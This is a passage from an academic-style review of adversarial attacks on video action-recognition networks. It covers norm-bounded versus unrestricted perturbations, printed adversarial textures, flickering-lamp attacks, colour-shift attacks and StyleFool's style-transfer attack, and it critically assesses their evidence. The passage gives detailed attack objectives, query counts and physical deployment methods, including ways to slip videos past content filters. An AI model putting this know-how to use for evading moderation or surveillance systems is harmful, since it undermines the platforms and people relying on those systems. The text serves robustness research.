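A classifier's worst-case error within a norm bound is usually intractable to compute exactly, but researchers can approximate it, and a single misclassified clip within the bound refutes a claim of perfect robustness. A defence with no stated threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A precise bound is also useful outside security, such as for testing worst-case behaviour or measuring how far machine vision still is from human vision.

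Carlini and colleagues also argue that a classifier that fails under a norm bound will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic conditions. They appear to reason that a realistic attacker is allowed to do everything the norm-bounded one is, and more. Someone allowed to recolour a whole scene is also allowed to change each value by 8/255, so any successful perturbation within that budget is available to them. The argument seems sound for an attacker who has the recogniser's weights and can submit the altered values directly, as long as the budget is too small to change the true label.

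Failure under a norm bound shows a weakness that a real attacker may not be able to exploit if they have less access or control than the test assumes. A white-box attack that nearly always works can succeed far less often when the attacker has to rely on transfer from another model. Carlini and colleagues note that such tests also assume the attacker controls the exact input values. Someone who puts an object in front of a camera does not, and someone who uploads a video to a platform that recompresses it controls them only roughly.

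A buyer also cannot use this argument to decide which of two recognisers is safer. If both fail under a norm bound, as undefended recognisers generally do, one could still resist colour changes much better than the other. Passing does not show that a recogniser resists such changes either, as Carlini and colleagues say explicitly. A norm-bounded test is therefore useful for finding faults, but a pass is poor evidence of safety.

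Researchers continue to use norm bounds anyway. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, describe L-p norms as increasingly controversial, but they build 576 attacks using L-0, L-2 and L-infinity because the field has converged on those three.

### Defining unrestricted examples

Removing the norm limit leaves the problem of what to put in its place. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing with human raters whether altered images look real, found the usual descriptions imprecise. They collected four properties that earlier benchmarks and competitions give to an unrestricted adversarial example:

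1. An attacker made it by changing an original, and no L-p bound on the input values describes the change.
2. A person would give it the same label as the original.
3. The model classified the original correctly and misclassifies the altered version.
4. A person who sees it on its own does not perceive it as modified.

Their formal definition starts from an original x with exactly one correct label, which the model f predicts. The attacker applies a transformation to obtain x′. If P_H(y | x) is the share of people who would give x the label y, and R_H(x) is their rating of how modified x looks, then x′ must satisfy

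- semantic preservation: the most common human label for x′ is the same as for x
- attack success: f(x′) differs from that label
- imperceptibility: | E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)] | ≤ Δ

Requiring one correct label excludes attacks that only move the output to another valid answer, such as from "texting" to "driving a car". Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance Δ at 0.2 in their study. Rating the originals matters because real images may look odd too. ImageNet contains old, low-resolution photographs with uneven lighting, and an altered image may share these flaws without counting as unnatural.

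Under this definition, an unrestricted attack can still have a norm limit on variables other than the input. In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) alter the internal variables of an image generator in small steps, which can change an object's colour or pose without limiting how much individual pixels change. Some later attacks set an explicit norm budget on such variables. Fazlija and colleagues count these as unrestricted because the budget keeps the image realistic but does not keep its pixels close to the original.

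Comparing attacks is difficult without a pixel budget. In *LocalStyleFool*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2024) compared their style-based video attack with StyleFool and with STDE, which pastes patches from other videos onto the clip. All three succeeded on every test video from UCF-101. In targeted attacks on C3D, STDE needed an average of 2,910 queries and StyleFool 73,104, but STDE's patches were large and sometimes covered the action. Cao and colleagues decided against giving the attacks the same norm budget because a larger budget would make STDE faster and its patch more obvious, while StyleFool's norm depends on the style image it uses. They kept each attack's default settings and compared appearance separately, so the query counts alone don't show which attack is better.

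Robustness is also harder to prove without a norm bound. Certified defences can guarantee a constant answer within a given radius of the input because a formula describes every permitted change. Poursaeed and colleagues report that their images bypass certified defences, but the certificates remain valid because the images lie outside the region they cover. Nobody has a formula for all inputs that look natural and keep their label, and the proof by Tramèr and colleagues suggests that an exact one would be as hard to obtain as a perfect classifier.

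Under this definition, an attack's success depends partly on human judgement. People cannot judge every step of an attack that runs for thousands of steps, so the attack has to optimise an automated measure of quality. Fazlija and colleagues report that such measures predict human perception poorly. They showed 346 participants the output of six published image attacks, and none of the attacks met the study's standard for imperceptibility. Taken strictly, the definition would therefore exclude much of the research that uses the term.

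The definition by Fazlija and colleagues is also stricter than many attackers need. The pirate in the boxing example has to preserve the content but doesn't care whether viewers notice an edit. The definition was also written for still images, so video needs an additional condition. Every frame of the alternating-offset clip could pass as natural on its own while the clip as a whole visibly flickers.

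### Patches, comments and printed textures

Authors disagree about whether an unrestricted perturbation may be conspicuous. Cao and colleagues list style changes, patches, flicker, extra frames and bullet-screen comments (viewers' remarks that move across the picture while the video plays) as unrestricted video attacks. Yet they consider these comments and unrelated stickers obvious enough to alert people. Poursaeed and colleagues also list patches as unrestricted, but require an adversarial image to be visually indistinguishable from real ones.

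Whether an adversarial patch counts as norm-bounded depends on the norm. A patch that covers 5% of the frame can change each value it covers by any amount, so it exceeds every usual L-infinity budget. But it leaves the other 95% of the values unchanged, so it fits within a generous L-0 budget.

Context also affects whether people find an overlay suspicious. Viewers may not notice one more comment on a platform where comments constantly cross the screen, but they would immediately notice the same text in security footage. Added frames are a different problem because the altered clip may differ in length from the original, and x′ − x is then undefined until someone decides which frames to compare.

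A recent physical attack shows how far a conspicuous change can go without hiding the action. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, designed TARA, which computes a single colourful texture for an attacker to print and attach to a flat surface in the scene. The attacker knows the network's weights but doesn't control how the camera or the object will move. For each frame x of a training video, TARA simulates the result as

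x̃ = (1 − M) · x + M · W(δ)

where δ is the texture, W distorts it to match its position and angle in that frame, and M marks the part that hands or other objects don't cover. The texture's values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Optimising one texture for many videos is difficult because a change that helps in one video often hurts in another. TARA first makes the network's internal features for different attacked videos more similar to each other and less similar to those of the clean versions. It then adjusts the texture to reduce the probability of the correct label. When Xia and colleagues trained the texture at a fixed position in the centre of the frame instead of tracking the surface through each video, its average success rate on unseen kitchen videos fell from 41.1% to 6.6%.

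The texture was tested on V-JEPA2-L, which learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video. The network had to recognise an action and anticipate the next one. On unseen videos with a simulated texture, the attack's success rate was 34.7% for recognition and 26.1% for anticipation. A plain black texture in the same place changed only 5.6% and 3.3% of the correct answers, so covering part of the scene explains little of the effect.

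For the physical test, Xia and colleagues attached the printed texture to real objects and filmed the actions again. They compared these recordings with matching ones that used a white patch instead, and with recordings of a texture they had optimised with an older method, expectation over transformation (EOT).

| Printed texture | Recognition | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| TARA | 28.2% | 32.1% |
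| EOT | 23.1% | 28.6% |

The effect persisted after printing and filming, although strong blur weakened it in simulations. The evidence that TARA works better than EOT in physical use is weak. The smallest samples that would produce the reported percentages are 39 clips for recognition and 28 for anticipation. With samples that small, TARA's lead would be two clips and one clip, respectively. Each comparison also uses two separate performances of an action, and a network's output may differ between them even without an attack. Testing a printed random texture would have helped to measure this variation, but the physical results don't include one.

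A separate group of people confirmed that the actions remained understandable, so TARA preserves the label, as required. Whether it also meets the requirement to look unmodified depends on what "modified" means. The patterned disc is visible, though in a kitchen it might pass for a sticker or a coaster, and nobody has edited the recording. There is also no original clip to subtract from the recording, because the texture was already in the scene when the camera started.

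## Changing colour and lighting

A lamp, like a printed texture, can alter a scene before the camera records it, but it affects the whole frame instead of one patch. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) uses this in a flickering attack designed specifically for video. The attack adds the same colour offset, one number each for red, green and blue, to every pixel of a frame and picks a new offset for the next frame.

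The attack therefore optimises only 3T numbers for a clip of T frames. That is 48 for a 16-frame clip with 602,112 colour values, and 270 for the 90-frame clips that Pony and colleagues used with I3D, which have about 13.5 million values. Edges, textures and objects stay where they were, so the attack can work only through the overall colour and how it changes over time.

### Keeping the flicker faint

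The attacker has white-box access and minimises

λ · [ β₁D₁(δ) + β₂D₂(δ) ] + (1/N) · Σ ℓ( P(xₙ + δ), yₙ )

where P gives the recogniser's class probabilities, yₙ is the true label of video n, and λ, β₁ and β₂ are weights. N is 1 for a pattern made for a single video and about 20,000 for a universal one. The two penalties are

D₁ = (1/3T) · Σ ‖δₜ‖₂²

D₂ = (1/3T) · Σ ( ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖₂² + ‖δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁‖₂² )

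D₁, which Pony and colleagues call thickness, grows with the size of the offsets. D₂, or roughness, grows when the offset jumps between neighbouring frames or abruptly changes direction, as in a one-frame flash. A constant offset has no roughness, however large it is.

The loss ℓ falls to zero once the highest-scoring wrong label exceeds the true one by a chosen margin. After that, only the penalties are left to minimise, so the optimiser makes the pattern fainter and smoother while keeping the margin. In one example with a margin of 0.05, the label changed after 40 steps, and most of the remaining 560 steps reduced the flicker.

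The two penalties can conflict. For a difficult juggling video, penalising only thickness gave a mean offset of 2.97% of the colour range and a mean change between frames of 4.84%. Penalising only roughness gave a mean offset of 7.45% and a mean change of 2.20%. Pony and colleagues judged the second pattern less noticeable even though its offsets were more than twice as large, but they report no test with viewers.

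### One video or any video

The attacks on I3D used Kinetics-400 videos and only the network that processes colour frames.

| Pattern made for | Success rate | Mean offset | Mean change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| One class (average of 100 classes) | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Any video | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Any video, starting at any frame | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

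On the 0–255 scale, the mean offset is about 2.6 steps for a single video and 46 for the pattern in the bottom row. The attacker needs the bottom-row pattern when they can't synchronise the pattern with the recogniser. Pony and colleagues trained it by shifting it a random number of frames at every training step.

Strong flicker confuses recognisers even when nobody has optimised it. Pony and colleagues measured this by capping the universal pattern's offsets and comparing it with two random ones. One shuffled the optimised offsets across frames and colour channels, and the other picked each offset at random from the pattern's lowest and highest values. The success rates on I3D were:

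| Cap on each offset | Optimised | Shuffled | Random extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (12.75 steps) | 26.2% | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| 10% (25.5 steps) | 58.4% | 22.9% | 23.6% |
| 15% (38.25 steps) | 78.1% | 29.3% | 34.2% |
| 20% (51 steps) | 93.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |

Shuffling the offsets leaves every L-p norm unchanged but reduces the attack's success by about half or more, so the attack depends heavily on their order. At 20%, though, random extremes alone fool I3D on nearly half the videos.

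The transfer results look weaker against the same controls. At the 20% cap, a pattern computed on R(2+1)D, an 18-layer video ResNet, fooled a related network, R3D, on 74.6% of videos. R3D's own pattern fooled it on 90.3%, but a shuffled copy of that pattern still fooled it on 57.6%. Much of the apparent transfer could therefore come from R3D's sensitivity to any kind of flicker.

### Testing with a real lamp

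For the physical test, Pony and colleagues placed a Wi-Fi-controlled colour bulb in a room where someone performed actions in front of a camera. A computer sent the pattern to the bulb and, twice a second, ran I3D on the latest 90 frames. The bulb started at about half its maximum brightness so that it could dim for negative offsets as well as brighten for positive ones. The researchers calibrated the bulb's colours to the camera, and they used smoother patterns because the bulb takes time to brighten and dim.

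One version of the test used a pattern computed for a recording of an action under steady light. A lamp then played the pattern in a similar scene where the person's position and clothes were different. In one example, I3D's label changed from "ironing" to "drawing" during the attack and returned to "ironing" afterwards. Both changes came after a delay, because the 90-frame input takes 3.6 seconds to refill at 25 frames per second. The other version used a universal pattern that required no knowledge of the scene or the action, but people could see the flicker.

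Pony and colleagues report the results of both versions only as example videos. They give no over-the-air success rate and no comparison with a randomly flickering bulb. The examples show that the attack can work with a real lamp, but not how often it works or how much the optimisation contributes.

Even after calibration, a lamp also differs from the simulated attack because real light brightens a white shirt much more than a black one, while the simulation adds the same amount to both. The examples worked anyway, which suggests some tolerance to this mismatch.

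More recent lighting attacks mostly target systems other than video classifiers. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) optimises several light sources at once to mislead vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) attacks the same kind of model in physical scenes, using localised light of a chosen shape and colour. That paper also lists earlier physical attacks on image models that used projectors, laser beams, shadows and reflected light. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) uses pulsed light against cameras that merge several exposures over time.

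*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) attacks robot-control models with a spotlight and, unlike the bulb test, includes random lighting as a control. On one set of simulated tasks, a robot's success rate fell from 81.2% in normal light to 15.4% under a random spotlight and 0% under an optimised one. Most of the drop came from having an unfamiliar light in the scene. Action recognisers may respond differently, but this result is a good reason to compare physical lighting attacks with random light.

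### A lighting change with a size penalty

The flickering attack has features of both norm-bounded and unrestricted perturbations. Its result resembles a change in lighting or a camera fault, and its basic objective sets no maximum size for the perturbation. But the thickness penalty is the squared L2 norm of the offsets divided by 3T, so optimisation still favours perturbations with a small norm.

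The single-video patterns have a mean offset of 2.6 steps, so many of them may fit within an ordinary budget of 8/255, although a pattern's largest offset could still exceed it. The universal patterns are far outside this budget.

The capped patterns are not unrestricted under Fazlija and colleagues' definition, because their norm is bounded. The visible universal pattern probably looks too modified to qualify either, although viewers might attribute it to a faulty lamp.

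### Colour attacks made for photographs

Six other colour attacks come from research on still images. Most work in a colour space that separates brightness from hue, because people recognise objects largely by shape and shading and tolerate changes in colour better than changes in outline.

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) introduced the simplest attack, SAE. It converts the image to hue, saturation and value (the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue values), then shifts the hue of all pixels by one amount and the saturation by another, leaving the value unchanged. For instance, shifting the hue a third of the way round the colour wheel turns a dull red pixel (200, 100, 100) into a dull green one (100, 200, 100), which changes its red and green values by 100 each.

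SAE chooses the hue and saturation shifts at random, trying up to 1,000 combinations and stopping at the first one that the classifier misclassifies. Early trials change almost nothing but hue, and later ones allow larger changes in saturation, so the attack favours images that are neither grey nor garish. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this reduced a network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the images, the first random hue was enough. Shifting every pixel by the same amount adds no noise, but it can produce unnatural colours, such as a green face.

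ReColorAdv replaces the single shift with a flexible mapping from old colours to new ones. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, define the mapping on a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 colours and interpolate between grid points. Each grid point holds a new colour, so the attack has 49,152 numbers to optimise, although any one image uses only part of the grid. Gradient descent adjusts them to minimise

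adversarial loss + 0.05 · Σ ‖ (change at one grid colour) − (change at its neighbour) ‖₂

ReColorAdv gives pixels that share a colour the same new colour, which preserves outlines and shading, and the second term makes similar colours change in similar ways. Each colour can move at most 0.06 along each axis of CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. Another version works on red, green and blue with a limit of 0.1. This version is strictly norm-bounded, with an L-infinity budget of 25.5/255, although papers usually list ReColorAdv among the unrestricted attacks.

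ACE is a simpler related attack. *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as adjusting each of the three colour channels separately with a curve made of straight segments, much like the curves tool in photo software. Gradients determine the shape of the curves. The result stays plausible because each curve applies to the whole image and the changes are fairly small.

cAdv uses a network trained to colourise images. Such a network fills in the colours of a picture from its brightness and a few colour hints, and the attack optimises the hints and their positions by gradient. Plausibility comes from what the network has learned about the colours of things. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), cAdv also groups the image's colours into clusters and changes only those with relatively high entropy, roughly the ones whose colour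 is hard to predict.

*ColorFool* (2019) uses a segmentation network to find people, sky, plants and water, where viewers easily notice a wrong colour, and keeps these regions within natural colour ranges. It can recolour other regions, such as walls or cars, much more freely. *Back in Black* (2021) notes that ColorFool changes only the two colour channels of the Lab colour space, not lightness. ColorFool finds its colours by repeated random trials. Yuan and colleagues object that the list of sensitive regions rests on its designers' intuition, which varies from person to person.

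Their own attack, Natural Color Fool (NCF), takes its colours from real photographs instead. It has a library of 20 colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of object or surface, and proceeds as follows:

1. It segments the image and draws a random distribution for each kind of region, then combines them in proportion to area.
2. It computes a 3 × 3 matrix T that moves the image's overall colours towards this combination: x′ = T(x − μ) + μ′, where μ and μ′ are the old and new mean colours.
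3. It repeats this for 50 random combinations and keeps the one that most increases the classifier's error.
4. It adjusts the nine entries of T by gradient for 15 steps, moving none of them by more than 0.2.

NCF runs its procedure ten times per image, for a total of 500 random recolourings and 150 gradient steps, and keeps the best result. It is mainly a random search, with some gradient tuning at the end.

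### Recolouring video frame by frame

*ReToMe-VA* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied all six attacks to video one frame at a time, as baselines for its own method. The tests used 400 Kinetics clips, one per class, that every recogniser in the study had classified correctly. The table gives the success rate when the attacker had the target model itself. Slow-50 and TPN-50 are convolutional networks built on a 50-layer ResNet, and the other three are transformers.

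| Attack | Method | Slow-50 | TPN-50 | VTN | Motionformer | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv | gradient | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| cAdv | gradient | 98.75% | 98.25% | 99.75% | 89.25% | 100% |
| ACE | gradient | 89.25% | 86.75% | 71.25% | 50.00% | 89.75% |
| SAE | random search | 37.75% | 36.25% | 48.75% | 72.00% | 72.50% |
| NCF | search, then gradient | 37.25% | 32.00% | 72.25% | 39.75% | 92.75% |
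| ColorFool | random search | 31.75% | 35.00% | 41.50% | 71.50% | 65.75% |

On the two convolutional networks, gradient-based attacks succeed more than twice as often as search-based ones. This difference is less consistent on the transformers. SAE and ColorFool both beat ACE on Motionformer, and NCF does slightly better than ACE on TimeSformer. Only ReColorAdv and cAdv work well on every model.

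The weakness of the search-based attacks on Slow-50 is specific to video. When Yuan and colleagues ran the same six attacks on photographs, with an 18-layer ResNet as the target, every attack had a success rate above 92%, although these rates are somewhat inflated because the network misclassified 16.1% of the unmodified images. Coordination between frames is a likely explanation. A gradient-based attack can change each frame so that the whole clip moves towards a wrong label, whereas colours drawn separately for each frame may push the classifier in different directions, so that their effects partly cancel out. Gao and colleagues give little detail on how they adapted the random searches to clips, so a weak adaptation could also be responsible.

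SAE uses only the predicted label, not gradients or probabilities, so calling all of these rates "white-box" understates what the searches can do. Its 37.75% on Slow-50 is close to what an attacker might achieve by only submitting clips and reading the labels, if the service allowed enough queries.

Recolouring each frame separately also makes the video flicker. If SAE shifts the hue by a third of the colour wheel in one frame and by two thirds in the next, a red shirt turns green and, a twenty-fifth of a second later, blue.

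Gao and colleagues measured this with the temporal-flickering score of VBench, a set of tests for generated video. The score subtracts the mean absolute difference between neighbouring frames from 255 and divides the result by 255, so a higher score means a steadier video.

| Attack | Flickering score | Mean difference between frames |
|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv | 93.00% | 18 steps |
| cAdv | 92.31% | 20 steps |
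| ACE | 90.19% | 25 steps |
| NCF | 85.02% | 38 steps |
| SAE | 80.61% | 49 steps |
| ColorFool | 76.88% | 59 steps |

Ordinary movement also counts as a difference between frames, and Gao and colleagues report no score for the unmodified clips. ReColorAdv's 18 steps may therefore be mostly motion that was already there, but that motion cannot explain ColorFool's extra 41 steps, because all the attacks started from the same clips. Another measure of theirs uses optical flow to shift each frame along with the motion before comparing it with the next. It ranks NCF and SAE as the least steady and puts ColorFool slightly ahead of ACE, so the exact order depends on the measure.

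None of the six attacks has a term like Pony and colleagues' roughness penalty. ReColorAdv is steadier, probably because it keeps every new colour close to the old one, which also limits how much neighbouring frames can diverge. SAE can use any hue, and ColorFool is similarly unrestricted outside the sensitive regions.

The obvious remedy is to choose one recolouring for the whole clip. SAE would then have two numbers to find per video, and the shirt would stay green throughout. Gao and colleagues did not include such a version, so the effect on SAE's success rate is unknown. Some results would still be unconvincing. Gao and colleagues describe the colour changes of SAE, ACE, ColorFool and NCF as easy to see in single frames, and SAE, cAdv and NCF were among the image attacks that failed the viewer study by Fazlija and colleagues.

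Treating frames separately can also make a perturbation fragile. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) examines perturbations that people add to their own videos to stop generative models from copying them. When the optimiser handled each frame independently, averaging neighbouring frames erased almost all of the effect, because the changes were unrelated from one frame to the next. Averaging would probably also weaken hues chosen at random for each frame, since a red, a green and a blue version of a shirt average to something close to grey. A slow drift in colour would survive averaging almost intact, so an attacker has a reason to prefer smooth changes even when no person will watch the video.

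## Changing the style of a video

Recolouring a clip one frame at a time makes it flicker, because the changes can differ from one frame to the next. StyleFool, which Cao and colleagues released in 2022 and published at a security conference in 2023, changes the colours and textures of the whole clip together and penalises flicker. It uses style transfer, which redraws one picture with the colours and textures of another while keeping the original layout. Style transfer is known mostly for making photographs look like paintings, but a clip that looked like a painting would give the attack away, so StyleFool takes its styles from frames of ordinary videos.

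As with V-BAD, the attacker sees only the top label and its probability and can make up to 300,000 queries per video. The attack selects a style image, transfers its style to the clip, and then searches near the result for a clip that the recogniser misclassifies.

### Choosing the style image

Cao and colleagues used 70% of each dataset's videos as a pool of styles and attacked videos from the other 30%. To find a style that suits a clip, StyleFool reduces the clip's first frame to three typical colours, called "colour themes". It sorts the pixels by whichever of red, green and blue varies most, splits them at the median, and splits again until it has three groups. It then takes the median colour of each group as a theme. It finds three themes for each candidate style image in the same way.

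StyleFool then places each theme in a cone of colours. For a colour with hue H, saturation S and value V, the coordinates are

X = 50 · V · S · cos H,  Y = 50 · V · S · sin H,  Z = 50√3 · (1 − V)

White lies at the centre of the cone's base and black at its tip, and no two colours are more than 100 apart. If φᵢ are the clip's themes and ψⱼ those of style image s, the colour distance is

D(s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖φᵢ − ψⱼ‖₂, for i and j from 1 to 3

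Because the sum covers all nine pairs, the rule favours fairly uniform frames over frames that match the clip's palette. For example, if the clip's three colours are each 10 apart, a style image with exactly the same colours scores 60, while an image in a single colour midway between them scores about 52, and the rule picks the lower score.

For an untargeted attack, StyleFool takes the image with the smallest D and makes no queries at this stage. A targeted attack also has to consider the chosen label t. The attacker repeats a candidate image until it fills a clip, submits the clip, and records the probability of t, or zero if t is not the top label. StyleFool then minimises

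D(s) + 10,000 · (1 − score)

The colour difference D is at most 900, so a difference of 0.09 in probability outweighs any difference in colour. Colour therefore affects the choice only between images that the recogniser assigns to class t with nearly equal confidence. This selection takes about 300 queries against C3D on UCF-101.

### Transferring the style

StyleFool produces the stylised clip xˢ by minimising

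L = Σᵢ [ α · content(xᵢ, xᵢˢ) + β · style(xᵢˢ, s) + γ · variation(xᵢˢ) ] + λ · Σᵢ temporal(xᵢˢ, xᵢ₊₁ˢ)

where xᵢ is frame i of the original. Two of the four terms use the internal features of VGG-19, an image network.

- The content term is the squared distance between the features of the original and stylised frames at a fairly deep layer. It keeps objects and people recognisable.
- The style term compares Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of features occurs together across a picture but not where. Matching them at five layers gives the frame the colours and textures of the style image without copying its layout.
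- The variation term adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise.
- The temporal term shifts each frame along the estimated motion and compares it with the next one, leaving out areas that were hidden. It penalises flicker without penalising movement, and it also helps the clip past a defence that looks for inconsistent frames.

The weights are α = 10, γ = 0.001 and λ = 1,000, with β set to 50 for untargeted attacks and 75 for targeted ones. The transfer takes 21 to 28 minutes and uses no queries. None of the four terms contains the recogniser's output, although Cao and colleagues tuned the weights on 25 UCF-101 videos with C3D as the target.

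Cao and colleagues argue that restyling is a better starting point than a perturbation computed on a surrogate. Minimising the style term brings the whole distribution of a frame's features closer to that of the style image, and they expect this shift to carry over to other networks, whereas a surrogate attack only changes one network's prediction. To test this, they attacked I3D with V-BAD and started a targeted attack on C3D from the resulting videos. This attack needed an average of 130,116 queries on UCF-101, compared with 65,066 when it started from stylised clips. The size of the initial change could explain some of this difference, because V-BAD has to keep its changes small and style transfer doesn't.

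### A bounded search around the stylised copy

If the recogniser still gives the right label, StyleFool estimates gradients from queries with NES and takes PGD steps, like the norm-bounded black-box attacks. An untargeted search starts at the stylised clip. A targeted search starts, like V-BAD's, from a video of class t, in this case the one that supplied the style image, and moves towards the stylised clip. The permitted distance shrinks from 1 to 0.05 along the way, and the attack succeeds once the clip satisfies

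‖x′ − xˢ‖∞ ≤ 0.05

Jiang and colleagues used the same budget for V-BAD. StyleFool is therefore an ordinary norm-bounded attack relative to the stylised copy xˢ, but it is unrestricted relative to the original clip x.

For targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, the published image-quality scores correspond to a root-mean-square difference of about 57 steps per value between StyleFool's videos and the originals, and about 9 between its videos and the stylised copies. V-BAD's videos differ from their originals by about 10. StyleFool's last stage therefore changes a clip about as much as V-BAD does, and nearly all the remaining change comes from the restyling.

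Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.20 greatly reduces the number of queries the attack needs. For targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, the average fell from 65,066 queries to 6,553, but the result can look like two videos laid over each other because traces of the starting video remain. Untargeted attacks avoid this problem because they start from the stylised clip. Their average fell from 3,811 queries to 813, with little visible difference.

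### Query counts

Cao and colleagues attacked C3D and I3D using 100 randomly chosen videos from each of UCF-101 and HMDB-51. They compared StyleFool with V-BAD, the heuristic attack of Wei and colleagues, and a plain NES attack, which is essentially StyleFool without the style transfer. The table gives the average number of queries on UCF-101, with success rates in brackets where they were below 100%.

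| Attack | C3D, untargeted | C3D, targeted | I3D, untargeted | I3D, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleFool | 3,811 | 65,066 | 6,643 | 30,876 |
| V-BAD | 12,646 | over 117,053 (85%) | 10,437 | over 56,680 (99%) |
| Heuristic | 19,131 | over 228,867 (60%) | 47,008 | over 260,463 (31%) |
| Plain NES | 24,202 | over 209,847 (62%) | 25,187 | over 91,495 (95%) |

"Over" marks averages that include attacks that reached the query limit. StyleFool succeeded in every attack, including those on HMDB-51. The comparison with plain NES shows how much starting from a stylised clip helps the search.

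StyleFool's lead over V-BAD is less certain for untargeted attacks on I3D. Jiang and colleagues reported that V-BAD needed 3,642 queries on the same dataset, with the same network type and budget, which is fewer than StyleFool needed. The two groups trained separate copies of I3D and used different test videos, so the figures are not strictly comparable. They do show that a baseline can perform very differently when another group runs it.

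The experiments also use only 16-frame clips, which last less than a second. One style image, chosen from the first frame, can suit a clip that short. Cao and colleagues expect longer videos with changing scenes to be harder, and suggest choosing several style images at regular intervals.

### Optimisation or fragility

C3D misclassified over half of the stylised UCF-101 clips before the search began. These clips are adversarial by the usual definition, but it is hard to call them the product of an optimised attack. In an untargeted attack, the style image depends only on colour and the transfer only on appearance, so before the search, only the loss weights have been fitted to the recogniser, and only loosely.

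An ablation shows how little the choice of style matters. Cao and colleagues took 25 videos from each dataset, attacked C3D, and varied the rule for choosing the style image. Every attack succeeded, with these average query counts:

| Style chosen by | Untargeted, UCF-101 | Untargeted, HMDB-51 | Targeted, UCF-101 | Targeted, HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 2,837 | 1,236 | 52,285 | 37,232 |
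| Colour | 2,228 | 937 | 77,642 | 49,227 |
| Confidence in t | not applicable | not applicable | 55,534 | 43,575 |
| Colour and confidence | not applicable | not applicable | 44,096 | 31,894 |

In untargeted attacks, a random style needed 27% more queries on UCF-101 and 32% more on HMDB-51. In targeted attacks, random styles did better than either criterion alone and somewhat worse than both together. These differences may be noise, because the full method needed 44,096 queries on the 25 UCF-101 videos here and 65,066 on the 100 videos of the main experiment, a larger gap than most changes of rule produced. Colour selection does seem to improve the look of the result, since random styles produced odd colours and textures in Cao and colleagues' examples.

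In a small pilot without queries, about 75% of stylised videos fooled the recogniser. Cao and colleagues present this as a sign that StyleFool could work on live streams, using a network trained in advance for each style. The result also suggests that these recognisers fail under most changes of style.

Untargeted attacks are therefore better described as restyling a video, which the recogniser already handles badly, and then running a short search on the clips it still gets right. A fair test would include a control that applies an arbitrary edit of similar size, such as a stock photo filter, to the same clips. Someone trying to get a video past a content filter has little reason to care about the distinction, because an error is just as useful if it took little searching to find. The distinction does affect how to fix the recogniser. If ordinary restyling causes the errors, training on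 restyled clips might remove many of them, whereas an optimised attack could search for any that remain.

In targeted attacks, by contrast, restyling alone rarely produces the chosen label. These attacks succeed mostly because of the optimisation, which takes tens of thousands of queries.

### What viewers noticed

Cao and colleagues recruited 160 people through an online marketplace for small tasks and split them evenly between two tests. In the naturalness test, each participant rated 10 adversarial and 10 clean videos on a five-point scale from "very unnatural" to "very natural". Ratings were positive for 51% of the adversarial videos and 57% of the clean ones. A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group of ratings tends to be higher than the other, gave p = 0.07. This is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so they could not reject the hypothesis of no difference, and they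 took this as support for the claim that the adversarial videos look natural.

A p-value of 0.07 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the two kinds of video were equally natural. This is weak evidence that they differ, and it doesn't support the inference that they are equally natural. A small study can easily miss a moderate difference.

To show equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference they would accept, then show that the plausible range of the true difference lies within that margin. If all 80 participants rated every video, each group has 800 ratings, and a simple 95% interval for the gap in positive ratings runs from about 1 to 11 percentage points. This calculation is rough because it treats each person's ratings as independent and reduces the five-point scale to whether a rating was positive, so it need not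 agree with the Mann–Whitney test. Still, the interval includes a gap of around 10 points, which few people would call no difference.

The realness test provides better evidence. Participants watched an adversarial video next to its clean original and could say which one was real, that both or neither were, or that they couldn't tell.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Only the clean video is real | 32% |
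| Only the adversarial video is real | 31% |
| Both are real | 25% |
| Neither is real | 4% |
| Unable to judge | 8% |

Cao and colleagues report an accuracy of 50.5%. The published shares reproduce this figure if each video counts separately and the undecided answers are left out. Everyone who answered "both" or "neither" then scores one right and one wrong, which pulls the result towards 50% regardless of what people can see. The split among people who chose only one video, 32% against 31%, is more informative. They were about as likely to pick the adversarial video as the clean one, even with the two side by side.

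An adversarial example must, by definition, leave the action recognizable to people, but neither test asked participants to name the action. The content term makes it likely that they could have.

A later study by the same group, reported in LocalStyleFool, was less favourable to StyleFool. Its 97 participants gave StyleFool's videos an average of 3.06 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.60 for clean videos. Cao and colleagues had a reason to look for faults in StyleFool because they were presenting an improved attack, but their explanation is plausible. Restyling every pixel with one image can give people green skin, which viewers notice at once.

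### Restyling selected regions

LocalStyleFool restyles only some regions of the frame and takes a separate style for each. It works on the video at its original resolution, because segmentation is unreliable once a clip has been shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels. The procedure is as follows:

1. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, divides the first frame into regions.
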